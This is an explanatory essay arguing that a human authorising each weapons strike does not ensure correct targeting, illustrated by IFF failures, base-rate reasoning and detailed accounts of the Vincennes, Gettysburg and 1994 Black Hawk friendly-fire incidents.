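# Human-in-the-loop control of weapons: why an operator does not guarantee that the right target is hit

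## What a human in the loop is, and how targets are misidentified

Under human-in-the-loop control, a weapon attacks a target only after a person authorises that attack. Governments, armed forces and campaign groups often treat this approval as the main protection against hitting the wrong people. Past wars provide a test of this belief, because people approved nearly every attack, and some of those attacks killed allies or civilians by mistake.

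People who agree on little else support keeping a human in the loop. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump had told *Time* magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. American commanders give the public the same assurance about strikes, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, and DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a congressman's call for "a very strong human in the loop". Among campaigners, the international coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or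 that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for rejecting the terms of Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let its products be used in fully autonomous weapons.

Many people who want a person involved in the decision also think that the person will get it right. In a study published by CNA (2018), an American research centre that works for the US Navy, the analyst Larry Lewis reviewed four years of United Nations talks about autonomous weapons. He found a widespread belief that human control over the trigger pull was a "panacea".

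The US Defense Department has never required a human in the loop for conventional weapons. A November 2024 essay in the magazine Providence criticizes officials for repeatedly reassuring audiences with a policy that does not exist. The department's directive on autonomy requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". The department has promised a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons.

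Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, observes that people who hold this belief presumably have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a computer warning of an American missile launch, correctly judged it false and did not pass it on. Another argument for the belief is that people can do things software cannot. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, points out that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that soldiers infer which from context and behaviour.

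Ramos bases his case for human decision-making on judgment, but his own judgment failed even though every source agreed. In August 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos still wants a human to make the decision in close ground combat, with machines to combine sensor feeds and flag contradictions.

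### Which loop?

By the usual definitions, a human is in the loop if a person must authorise each attack. A human is on the loop if the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if nobody authorises or supervises the attack. The Cipher Brief gives two Ukrainian examples. Avengers, an AI platform, finds up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage, but people validate the targets. That makes it a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information or recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. The Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming Russian drones without a person's approval for each one.

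Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that these terms are not agreed legal categories. Their meaning also depends on which steps are counted as part of the loop. Providence gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. A pilot picks out an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile, which later switches on its own radar and calculates the interception itself. The human is in the loop if it includes the decision to fire at that aircraft, but not if it covers only the last part of the flight.

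A harder case is a strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 that killed three civilians. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by Outlook India, Russian operators directed a drone towards a gas station, and the drone's onboard computer then selected the object to hit, probably propane tanks. A person had approved an attack on the gas station but had not approved the specific object. For mistaken attacks, what matters is human control over the choice of the particular target, since that is where the mistake occurs.

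### How often the wrong target is the problem

Misidentification means attacking a person or object mistaken for an enemy or a military target. It differs from collateral damage, in which the weapon hits a real military target and harms civilians nearby. Mistakenly attacking one's own or allied forces is called friendly fire, or fratricide. Soldiers blame much misidentification on the fog of war, meaning the incomplete, late and contradictory information that people in combat must act on.

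CNA reports that friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 percent, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Afghanistan, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted. The friendly-fire share was higher in the 1991 Gulf War, at 35 of 148 American combat deaths, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of the US Congress. Military writers had long assumed a friendly-fire rate of about 2 percent, but the agency found a far higher share wherever good records existed.

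These figures are shares of losses, not of decisions, so they do not show how often a soldier who authorises fire is wrong. Nobody counted the correct decisions or the times when someone looked again and held fire. The figures do show that many mistakes still occur when a person approves fire, as people routinely did in these wars.

One of the Afghan cases shows how reasonable such a mistake can look. On 15 May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar saw four figures digging and moving rocks on a ridge, close to a position from which fighters had attacked them before. The post had been attacked every day of the previous week. None of the figures wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to carry a weapon across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four others, aged 6 to 17. The girls had been cutting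 grass with sickles and using their headscarves to carry it. The first information from another source came from the district police, an hour too late. Knowing who normally worked on that ridge might have prevented the attack.

### Radio, radar and eyes

The main technical aid for identifying aircraft is identification friend or foe, or IFF. Radar created the need for it, because operators could now detect an aircraft at night, through cloud and far beyond visual range, but saw only a blip. Modern systems turn the blip into a track, which is the radar system's displayed record of a moving object, including its speed, height, course and assigned identity. IFF helps to supply the identity. An interrogator sends a coded radio query on one frequency, a transponder on the aircraft replies on another, and a valid reply marks the aircraft as a friend.

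Both the query and the reply need encryption. An enemy who could forge the reply could fly through the defences as a friend, and one who could forge the query could make friendly aircraft reveal their positions. So armed forces change the keys often and must get the new ones to every aircraft and missile battery. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that some American air defence units in Europe found this so burdensome that it stifled their training.

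IFF can identify friends but not enemies, because an aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, neutral, a friend with a dead transponder or an ally without the equipment. How an operator treats that aircraft depends on the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when to fire. In wartime, the US Navy treated an aircraft approaching a carrier as hostile until it proved friendly or at least harmless, because a single attacker can do enormous damage there. Fighter crews defending a wide area could make the opposite assumption, since another layer of defence stood behind them.

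The exchange can also fail when both sides have the equipment. The Pentagon's 2009 report *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5* recorded false targets, swapped tracks and reliability below the required level in tests of Mode 5, a newer encrypted version. Five years later, *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*, from the same test office, DOT&E, noted deficiencies when the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems sent the queries. These results are old and are weak evidence about the equipment now in service.

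Other techniques look for positive signs of an enemy. For example, a radar can recognise the type of engine from the slight change in frequency that its spinning blades give to the echo. But very different aircraft can use the same type of engine. In 1991, even correctly identifying the equipment could mislead, because Syria, an ally, had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew some of the same French aircraft as France.

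The Office of Technology Assessment judged that identifying targets by eye is neither simple nor reliable. Many weapons can hit targets too far away for anyone to see whether they are friend or enemy, and from some angles an American F-18 resembles a Russian Su-27. In US tank training, mistaken attacks on friendly forces became less common as the range shortened, but were common again at very short range, because tanks get that close only in a chaotic melee.

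Expectation also contributes to misidentification. Gunners in air defence exercises were much more likely to judge an aircraft hostile if the previous one had attacked them. Fear has a similar effect. A shooter who feels safe will wait to be certain before firing, while one who feels in immediate danger may fire unless there is strong evidence that the target is friendly.

On 28 March 2003, two American A-10 pilots near Basra saw orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was one of the panels that allied vehicles carried to prevent friendly fire. They radioed their controller, who replied that they were well clear of friendly forces. The pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets, the kind of target they expected, and attacked. They killed one British soldier, wounded four and destroyed two armoured vehicles. The pilots had seen the panels and had time to check by radio, and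 a correct answer would have stopped the attack.

So a wrong identification is often the last of several errors. A US Army review of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam attributed 45 percent to poor coordination and 26 percent to misidentification. Britain's Ministry of Defence similarly defines combat identification as a combination of knowledge of the wider situation, identification of the individual target, and tactics and procedures. According to the National Audit Office (2002), the definition includes tactics and procedures "because no purely technical solution exists". Lewis goes further and would spread human control over the whole targeting process.

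### Why a second opinion may be worth nothing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar system shows 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and that an operator judges both hostile and non-hostile tracks correctly 95 percent of the time. On average, he will call 9.5 of the 10 hostile tracks hostile, but also 5 percent of the other 990, which is 49.5. So 84 percent of the 59 tracks he calls hostile are not hostile.

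The operator's false alarms outnumber his real detections, despite his low error rate, because enemies are rare among the tracks he judges. If 500 of the 1,000 tracks had been hostile, the same operator would have been wrong about only 5 percent of those he called hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1993 that when one side dominates the sky, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably a friend, and a missing IFF reply will hardly justify firing.

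Now add a second reviewer, who is also right 95 percent of the time and who looks only at the 59.

| Who checks the tracks (invented numbers) | Hostile, called hostile | Not hostile, called hostile | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| Plus a second person who relies on the first one's information | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| Plus a second person who repeats half of the false alarms and checks the rest independently | 9.0 | 26.0 | 74% |
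| Plus a fully independent second check | 9.0 | 2.5 | 22% |

The reason is easiest to see in odds. Before anyone looks, the odds that a track is hostile are 10 to 990. A hostile verdict is 19 times as likely for a hostile track as for any other (95 percent against 5 percent), so it multiplies those odds by 19. An independent check, meaning one that uses different information or reasoning from the first identification, multiplies them by 19 again. A colleague who reads the same wrong label off the same screen leaves the odds unchanged, and so do ten such colleagues. The third row shows that partly shared information, which is normal in a headquarters or a ship's control room, takes away most of the benefit of a second check.

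Requiring two independent checks to agree lets through nearly one hostile track in ten, compared with one in twenty for a single operator, and that may be too many for a ship under missile attack. It also matters whether a check is added to the others or replaces them. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a device that is right 90 percent of the time is adequate as a last check after human eyes and common sense, but disastrous as a substitute for them.

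Ramos had fewer independent checks in Khowst than he seemed to have. The intercepts showed that enemy fighters were close, but not that they were the people in the snipers' scopes. The machine gunners confirmed movement that the snipers had already reported as hostile. The problem was even clearer at Nasiriyah in Iraq on 23 March 2003, when a Marine company under heavy fire called for air support without knowing that a sister company had crossed a bridge to the north. The A-10 pilots who responded were told that no friendly forces were there. They made at least eight attacks in about 20 minutes and killed at least ten Marines, while the first company urged them not to let the "enemy" back over the bridge. Several people took part in the decision to attack, but they all relied on the same false picture, which the sister company's position would have corrected.

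The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, a bill that U.S. Representative Don Beyer drafted in July 2026, would require human oversight, approval or a human in the loop for lethal uses of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. For five years it would also make operators verify each target with a second source or with data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This comes close to requiring an independent check, but a human report can repeat the machine's mistake. Missile defence is exempt.

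When a machine makes the first identification, two habits can undermine the human check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to overlook what the machine did not flag. Keating sees this bias in an episode from the 2026 war with Iran, when US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried nuclear components. Aircraft were already in the air before anyone found the error. Keating's reading is plausible but unproven, because the published account does not establish how the analyst used the AI. Algorithm aversion is the opposite habit of rejecting a machine's output in favor of one's own separate judgment, even when the machine's output is more reliable.

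## Two Aegis cruisers: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and a US Navy jet in 2024

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, use this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The Navy's own investigation does not support this account. The crew did misreport accurate data, but Aegis had never shown them what kind of aircraft it was.

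That investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), better known as the Fogarty report. Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded what the sensors detected and which buttons most operators pressed. The tapes did not cover the consoles of the captain and his two senior advisers, so the team had to rely on testimony for those three.

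### What Aegis displays and who decides

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Four large screens on the Vincennes showed tracks as symbols on a flat map, each with a line showing its course and speed. Operators could attach a short label to a track, such as "F-14". The large screens could not show live altitude, so someone had to select the track at a console and read its altitude from a small text display.

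IFF replies reached the crew by two routes. Aegis queried aircraft automatically and matched the replies to tracks. The identification supervisor could also query aircraft with a separate box that he aimed by hand at a particular area, but the replies did not always come from the aircraft whose track he had selected. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, so a Mode III reply proves little about an aircraft's identity. Mode II was a military mode, and the crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used code 1100 in it.

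The crew handled all this in the combat information centre, the room from which they fought. Only the captain, Will Rogers, and his tactical action officer could release weapons, and the tactical action officer was also running the ship's gun battle that morning. Rogers relied for information about aircraft on an air-warfare adviser at his left, who also had to keep headquarters informed by radio. A less experienced officer had taken over the regular post of anti-air coordinator. Below them, petty officers watched individual tracks and called out what they saw over a crowded internal voice circuit.

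### Seven minutes

Iranian gunboats had been challenging merchant ships in the strait. At about 06:15 Greenwich time one group fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, went after the boats and opened fire at 06:43. The Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. At 06:47, Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iranian fighters.

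| Time | Distance and altitude on the tapes | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 feet | An operator labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track from Iran |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | The ship sent its first warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The first warning went out on the civil distress frequency. The identification supervisor reported Mode II code 1100 and a possible F-14, and another operator put "F-14" on the large screen. One of the ship's guns jammed |
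| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare adviser told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters agreed but required a warning first. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | USS Sides, another frigate, sent the last civil-frequency warning. Late in this minute a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending |
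| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left at 06:54:22 and hit 21 seconds later, at 13,500 feet |

The F-14 label came from the hand-aimed IFF box. When the supervisor selected the airliner at take-off, he aimed the box at Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered his query, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. Fogarty's team concluded that he had attributed another aircraft's reply to the airliner, though they could not identify that aircraft. Flight 655 had answered the automatic queries only with Mode III, code 6760.

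Several people in the room believed the ship's signals-intelligence section had also reported an F-14, but the man on duty there denied it. Fogarty thought the section probably had raised the alert, but General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, did not endorse that finding. The apparent second report may have been a repetition of the first.

The report of a descent came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who feared that the officers would forget the aircraft during the gun battle. He used every gap on the circuit to update them, and toward the end he was yelling. His own console would have shown a steady climb. The air-warfare adviser had the same figures in front of him, but he did not look at them and told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was diving toward the ship. He later said that he "had no reason to doubt" his petty officers.

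The ship's radio warnings contradicted him. Between 06:49 and 06:52, operators reading from their consoles told the aircraft that it was at 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Nobody in the room seems to have compared the warnings with what he was saying.

Those warnings had little chance of working. The two ships sent nine, five of them on the military frequency. The task force told arriving crews that airliners did not answer on that frequency. The other four went out on the civil distress frequency and mostly described an unknown aircraft by its course and speed. Fogarty's team judged that a pilot could not tell from this which aircraft was meant. The airliner's crew were busy with their climb and with two air traffic control centres, and probably were not listening to the distress frequency. But those in the ship's control room took the silence as evidence of an attack.

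Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time watching the boats. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he waited because it was not giving off the radar signals he expected from a fighter. He could not wait much longer, because his missiles became less effective inside ten miles and Iranian aircraft carried a missile with a range of 13 miles. The rules of engagement required positive identification before firing, except against an aircraft that showed hostile intent, and a silent aircraft diving at the ship seemed to show such intent.

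Past experience would also have led the crew to expect a military aircraft. In the previous month, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and 2 were airliners. But crews challenge only aircraft that already look suspicious, so these figures did not reflect the overall traffic at Bandar Abbas. Ten airline flights were due to leave there that day, whereas the F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day.

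### Scenario fulfilment

Witnesses remembered the aircraft diving, but the tapes showed it climbing, so Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that a particular event is under way may unconsciously reject or distort data that do not fit it. The information coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and a descent was consistent with an attack.

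The idea is plausible, but the doctors arrived after the hearings had closed and could only apply it in hindsight. Fogarty wrote that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". His team also suggested a simpler mistake, that the coordinator may have called out only the shrinking distance and listeners may have taken it for altitude. The aircraft had last been at about 11,000 feet, so "eleven, ten, nine" would have sounded like a descent.

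The track numbers may also have caused confusion. The Vincennes first used the number 4474 for the airliner, then switched to 4131, the number the Sides was using. At 06:51 a British warship gave 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. A Vincennes operator briefly called up that track, which was moving at 448 knots. The identification supervisor later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, although its real speed was about 380. Fogarty's team ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once, but someone could still have called up the old number.

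The crew's recollections made the mistaken report of a descent look better supported than it was. An air control supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, a figure that also went into the ship's report of the engagement. The airliner's wreckage fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit. Three other people on watch backed the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that view independently.

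Headquarters could not provide an independent check either, because the commander who agreed to the attack had no working data link and knew only what the Vincennes told him. Reports of the aircraft's identity and behaviour had passed through several people and two levels of command, and nobody checked them against the radar data when deciding whether to fire.

### Why USS Sides judged the aircraft differently

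USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, followed the same aircraft on its own radar. Its captain decided that the aircraft was not a threat after considering how far from his ship it would pass, how little an F-14 could do to a ship, the absence of radar signals from the aircraft, and what earlier flights had done. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

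So he made the right decision without establishing that the aircraft was an airliner. Two of his sailors took it for a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for this regular service, because of its Mode III code and its behaviour. They said they had told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another man on Sides recalled growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

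Sides had an easier task, because the aircraft was crossing its path instead of coming straight at it and the ship was not firing at gunboats. But it also had a second set of sensors, and its crew had not watched the F-14 report spread around their own room, as the crew of the Vincennes had. Sides had come under Rogers's tactical command at 06:51, but the Fogarty report's timeline has no entry showing anyone on Sides passing these doubts to him. A call saying that the aircraft was climbing and looked like the Dubai flight might have stopped the attack.

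### What Aegis had and had not identified

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an earlier study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also states that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The tapes do record the climb, along with the aircraft's position, course, speed and the reply Mode III 6760. All of these were consistent with an airliner, but none proved it, since military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed the airline routes.

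People entered every identity that the investigation records for the track. One operator entered "unknown assumed enemy" under a standing order, and another entered "F-14" after the supervisor's report. Aegis had an automatic identification rule, but it applied to aircraft flying above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, which it labelled as assumed enemies. Crowe wrote that the makers had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that doing so was "still a matter for human judgment".

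Flight 655 is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because there was no machine verdict for the crew to reject. They failed to read measurements on their consoles, and they accepted a stray IFF reply too readily, which is closer to automation bias. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. That is a good reason to look at the data, but it does not show that a machine would have recognised the airliner.

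### The official verdict and its critics

The first public accounts were wrong. In a statement that day, President Reagan called the shootdown "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Crowe told the press that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. It had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* when Fogarty's findings came out. John Buche, a State Department diplomat, remembered the government as being in "full damage-control mode", according to ADST's oral history *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014).

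Fogarty corrected the facts but found no negligence, and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and used. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. Iran's government maintains that the United States shot the aircraft down recklessly after provoking Iranian forces. Some outside analysts blame Rogers's aggressiveness, while others blame wider failures of communication on the ship, according to the encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*.

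The senior officers who endorsed the findings disagreed about the cause. Crist thought that the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal", but Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Crowe also argued that the F-14 label was not a critical error, because the crew would have treated an "assumed hostile" aircraft in the same way. If he was right, correcting the label would not have saved the airliner, because the standing order already put the burden of proof on any aircraft from Iran. The covering letters in the U.S. Department of Defense's investigation show that Crist wanted to censure one officer, but Crowe advised against it and the Defense Secretary, Frank Carlucci, had the censure withdrawn.

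Fogarty proposed an option to show altitude on the large screens, an IFF box that would follow the selected track, a stronger anti-air coordinator and exercises with simulated airliners. Crowe added that a senior officer should confirm any report that changed the picture just before firing. Crist said he would correct the order that labelled every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. Carlucci approved the recommendations, as amended, and sent them to the Navy. The investigation does not show whether the Navy carried them out.

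Fogarty advised against changing the rules of engagement. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised getting more aircraft to look at a contact. But it still said that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Kahn and colleagues nevertheless see the Navy's practice as favouring human judgment, while the Army relies more on automation in its Patriot missile batteries.

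### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a jet from the carrier it was protecting, the Harry S. Truman. Gettysburg directed air defence for the carrier's group in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. The cruiser was the first ship to complete a years-long modernisation programme, according to American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025). The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025.

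The cruiser Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the carrier's group, and had rejoined it just three days before the incident, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the group's first strikes on Yemen, which the carrier launched on the evening of 21 December. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the air wing's air defence plan for that night lacked full approval and did not reach every unit.

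The Gettysburg's two main aids for recognising friendly jets were both unreliable. Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening. The IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. At times it showed out-of-date replies, left out replies in the encrypted Mode 5 or failed to match replies with the ship's shared radar picture. The watch changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar.

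The Houthis hit back sooner than the crew expected, and commanders sent some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern. Later that night, his team believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s approaching the carrier appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile. Investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown that the jets were friendly.

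The ship fired at about 23:25 Greenwich time. The first jet's crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it struck, and rescuers picked them up. About a minute later, the second crew saw another missile coming. The pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg's crew had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

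People did object, but too late or without effect. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on what the group had taken for a missile, yet the group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to stop, but does not identify the callers. The launches were so close together that even a prompt order might not have saved the second jet from attack, but it would have protected the third. In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy also faulted the cruiser's crew for a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that the people around Hodges did not push back hard enough.

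Neither press account gives the time Hodges had before the first shot. He might not have fired if he had known whether the carrier still had jets in the air and whether his IFF was working. The carrier's crew could have told him about the jets, and people on his own ship knew about earlier IFF failures.

The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. It says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships, and has started 15 training initiatives.

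### What 36 years of better equipment changed

The Gettysburg's crew had an easier problem than the Vincennes's crew, who had to identify a foreign aircraft from signals that any aircraft could send. The Gettysburg's crew only had to recognise jets from their own carrier, and those jets had encrypted IFF and data links for that purpose.

Better equipment also makes a missing mark stronger evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine in ten aircraft approaching a carrier are friendly, and that working equipment marks 99 percent of friends and no enemies. An unmarked aircraft then has about a 92 percent chance of being hostile. If the equipment has failed and marks nobody, the chance is still 10 percent. An unmarked aircraft looks the same on the screen in both cases, so operators who have learned to rely on a good system can make a worse mistake when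 it fails without their knowledge.

On the Vincennes, people passed on false information although the main sensors worked, whereas on the Gettysburg the identification equipment was faulty and people did not pass that on. Both captains had to decide quickly, during an attack by a real enemy, about a track that others had already labelled. Nobody with better information in either control room changed the captain's decision.

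The Navy's standard for judging its captains did change. Fogarty assessed Rogers on the information "available to and used by" him and found him prudent. The later investigators judged Hodges's decision on everything available to him, including warning signs he missed, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". Rogers would have fared worse under that test, because the console of the officer beside him showed the airliner's true altitude.

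## Fighter pilots who shot down their own side: Iraq in 1994 and the Gulf in 2026

Unlike the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, who fired at aircraft they could not see, a fighter pilot can fly closer and look. On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 pilots did so over northern Iraq, but they mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, no machine had chosen the target, and the helicopters were not threatening anyone.

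Since 1991, as part of Operation Provide Comfort, the United States and its allies had kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area north of the 36th parallel to protect the Kurds. Each day fighters searched this no-fly zone before other aircraft went in. An AWACS, a large radar plane, tracked and directed the traffic from Turkish airspace. The Black Hawks worked for the operation's ground headquarters at Zakhu, just inside the zone. That day they were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and a US political adviser.

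An Air Force accident board under Major General James Andrus investigated for six weeks and took testimony from 137 witnesses. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later reviewed the board's work and interviewed more than 160 people. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) accepts the board's main conclusion but corrects its account of the IFF codes and of who could have stopped the attack. The evidence about what the pilots saw is weaker. Leveson, Allen and Storey note in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the lead pilot forgot to switch on his cockpit video and that both men testified under threat of prosecution.

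### Eight minutes

The helicopters left Zakhu at 10:54 for Irbil, a city deep inside the zone, and told the AWACS crew they were leaving. At 11:11 they entered mountainous terrain and the AWACS crew lost them on radar, according to a chronology in The Virginian-Pilot (1994). The F-15s entered the zone at 11:20. Captain Eric Wickson led, with his squadron commander, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, as his wingman.

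Two minutes later Wickson's radar picked up a low, slow contact 40 miles away. He queried it by IFF, got no steady friendly reply and reported it to the AWACS. A controller answered "clean there", meaning his screen showed nothing at that spot. When Wickson reported the contact again, a controller said he now had radar returns there, but did not say whose they were.

At 11:28 Wickson made one pass and identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Russian-made type that Iraq flew. He asked May to confirm. May made his own pass and called "Tally two". Wickson told the AWACS that the F-15s were engaging, tried the IFF once more and fired at about 11:30. May then destroyed the other helicopter on Wickson's instruction. The AWACS crew first learned that something might be wrong 45 minutes later, when someone asked them to locate the Black Hawks.

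### The missing reply

The F-15s could send IFF queries in several modes. Mode I was a general signal with 32 possible codes, and the operation used code 42 over Turkey and 52 inside the no-fly zone. The Black Hawks were still on 42. Other helicopter pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had told them it was wrong. Mode II gave each aircraft its own number, and the Black Hawks had set theirs correctly, but Wickson had planned to rely on Mode I and the encrypted Mode IV.

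His first Mode IV query got a friendly reply, which he reported that day as a positive response. Nine days later he told the board that the reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to an "anomaly" in the equipment. His next two Mode IV queries got no reply, and neither did May's only query.

Andrus concluded that the wrong code explained the missing Mode I reply. GAO disagreed, relying on a later Air Force analysis. Wickson's display should have shown any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever its code, with the settings he described for some of his queries. The AWACS was receiving both from the helicopters at the time.

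Nobody has explained the Mode IV failure. Andrus's signed opinion, an appendix to the printed edition of GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, lists several possible causes. The pilots may have selected the wrong mode, their equipment may have misread the replies, the two helicopters' signals may have garbled each other, or mountains may have blocked the signal. Andrus thought the Army crews might have loaded the wrong codes, but the Army's commander in Europe objected that no evidence supported this. In tests a few days later, Wickson's set worked normally, but May's could not display Mode IV test signals.

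Wickson had received one brief friendly reply, in the mode that is hardest to forge, and then silence. Silence proves little in IFF, but he dismissed the reply as a fault and relied on the silence. This made sense if no friendly aircraft could be there, and he had good reason to think so because the F-15s were supposedly the first aircraft into the zone. Leveson and colleagues also write that almost everyone had told the pilots to expect no friendly helicopters.

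### Two passes

Wickson flew past about 1,000 feet to one side of the helicopters and 500 feet above them. He told GAO that he stayed high as long as he could because he worried about ground fire, the terrain and other aircraft, and that he looked at the helicopters for three to four seconds. He saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour. He assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, though he conceded that Hinds there could also have been Syrian or Iranian.

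The board staged and filmed passes by an F-15 over a Black Hawk and found that the pilots had been too fast, too high or too far away to have much chance of seeing the markings. The Black Hawks also carried fuel tanks on stub wings, where a Hind carries weapons. According to Leveson and colleagues, none of the pilots' training pictures showed a Black Hawk with these tanks, and the Army had taken its pictures from the ground. Wickson checked what he had seen against a book of silhouettes, but he had seen an unfamiliar shape for only a few seconds and had little to compare.

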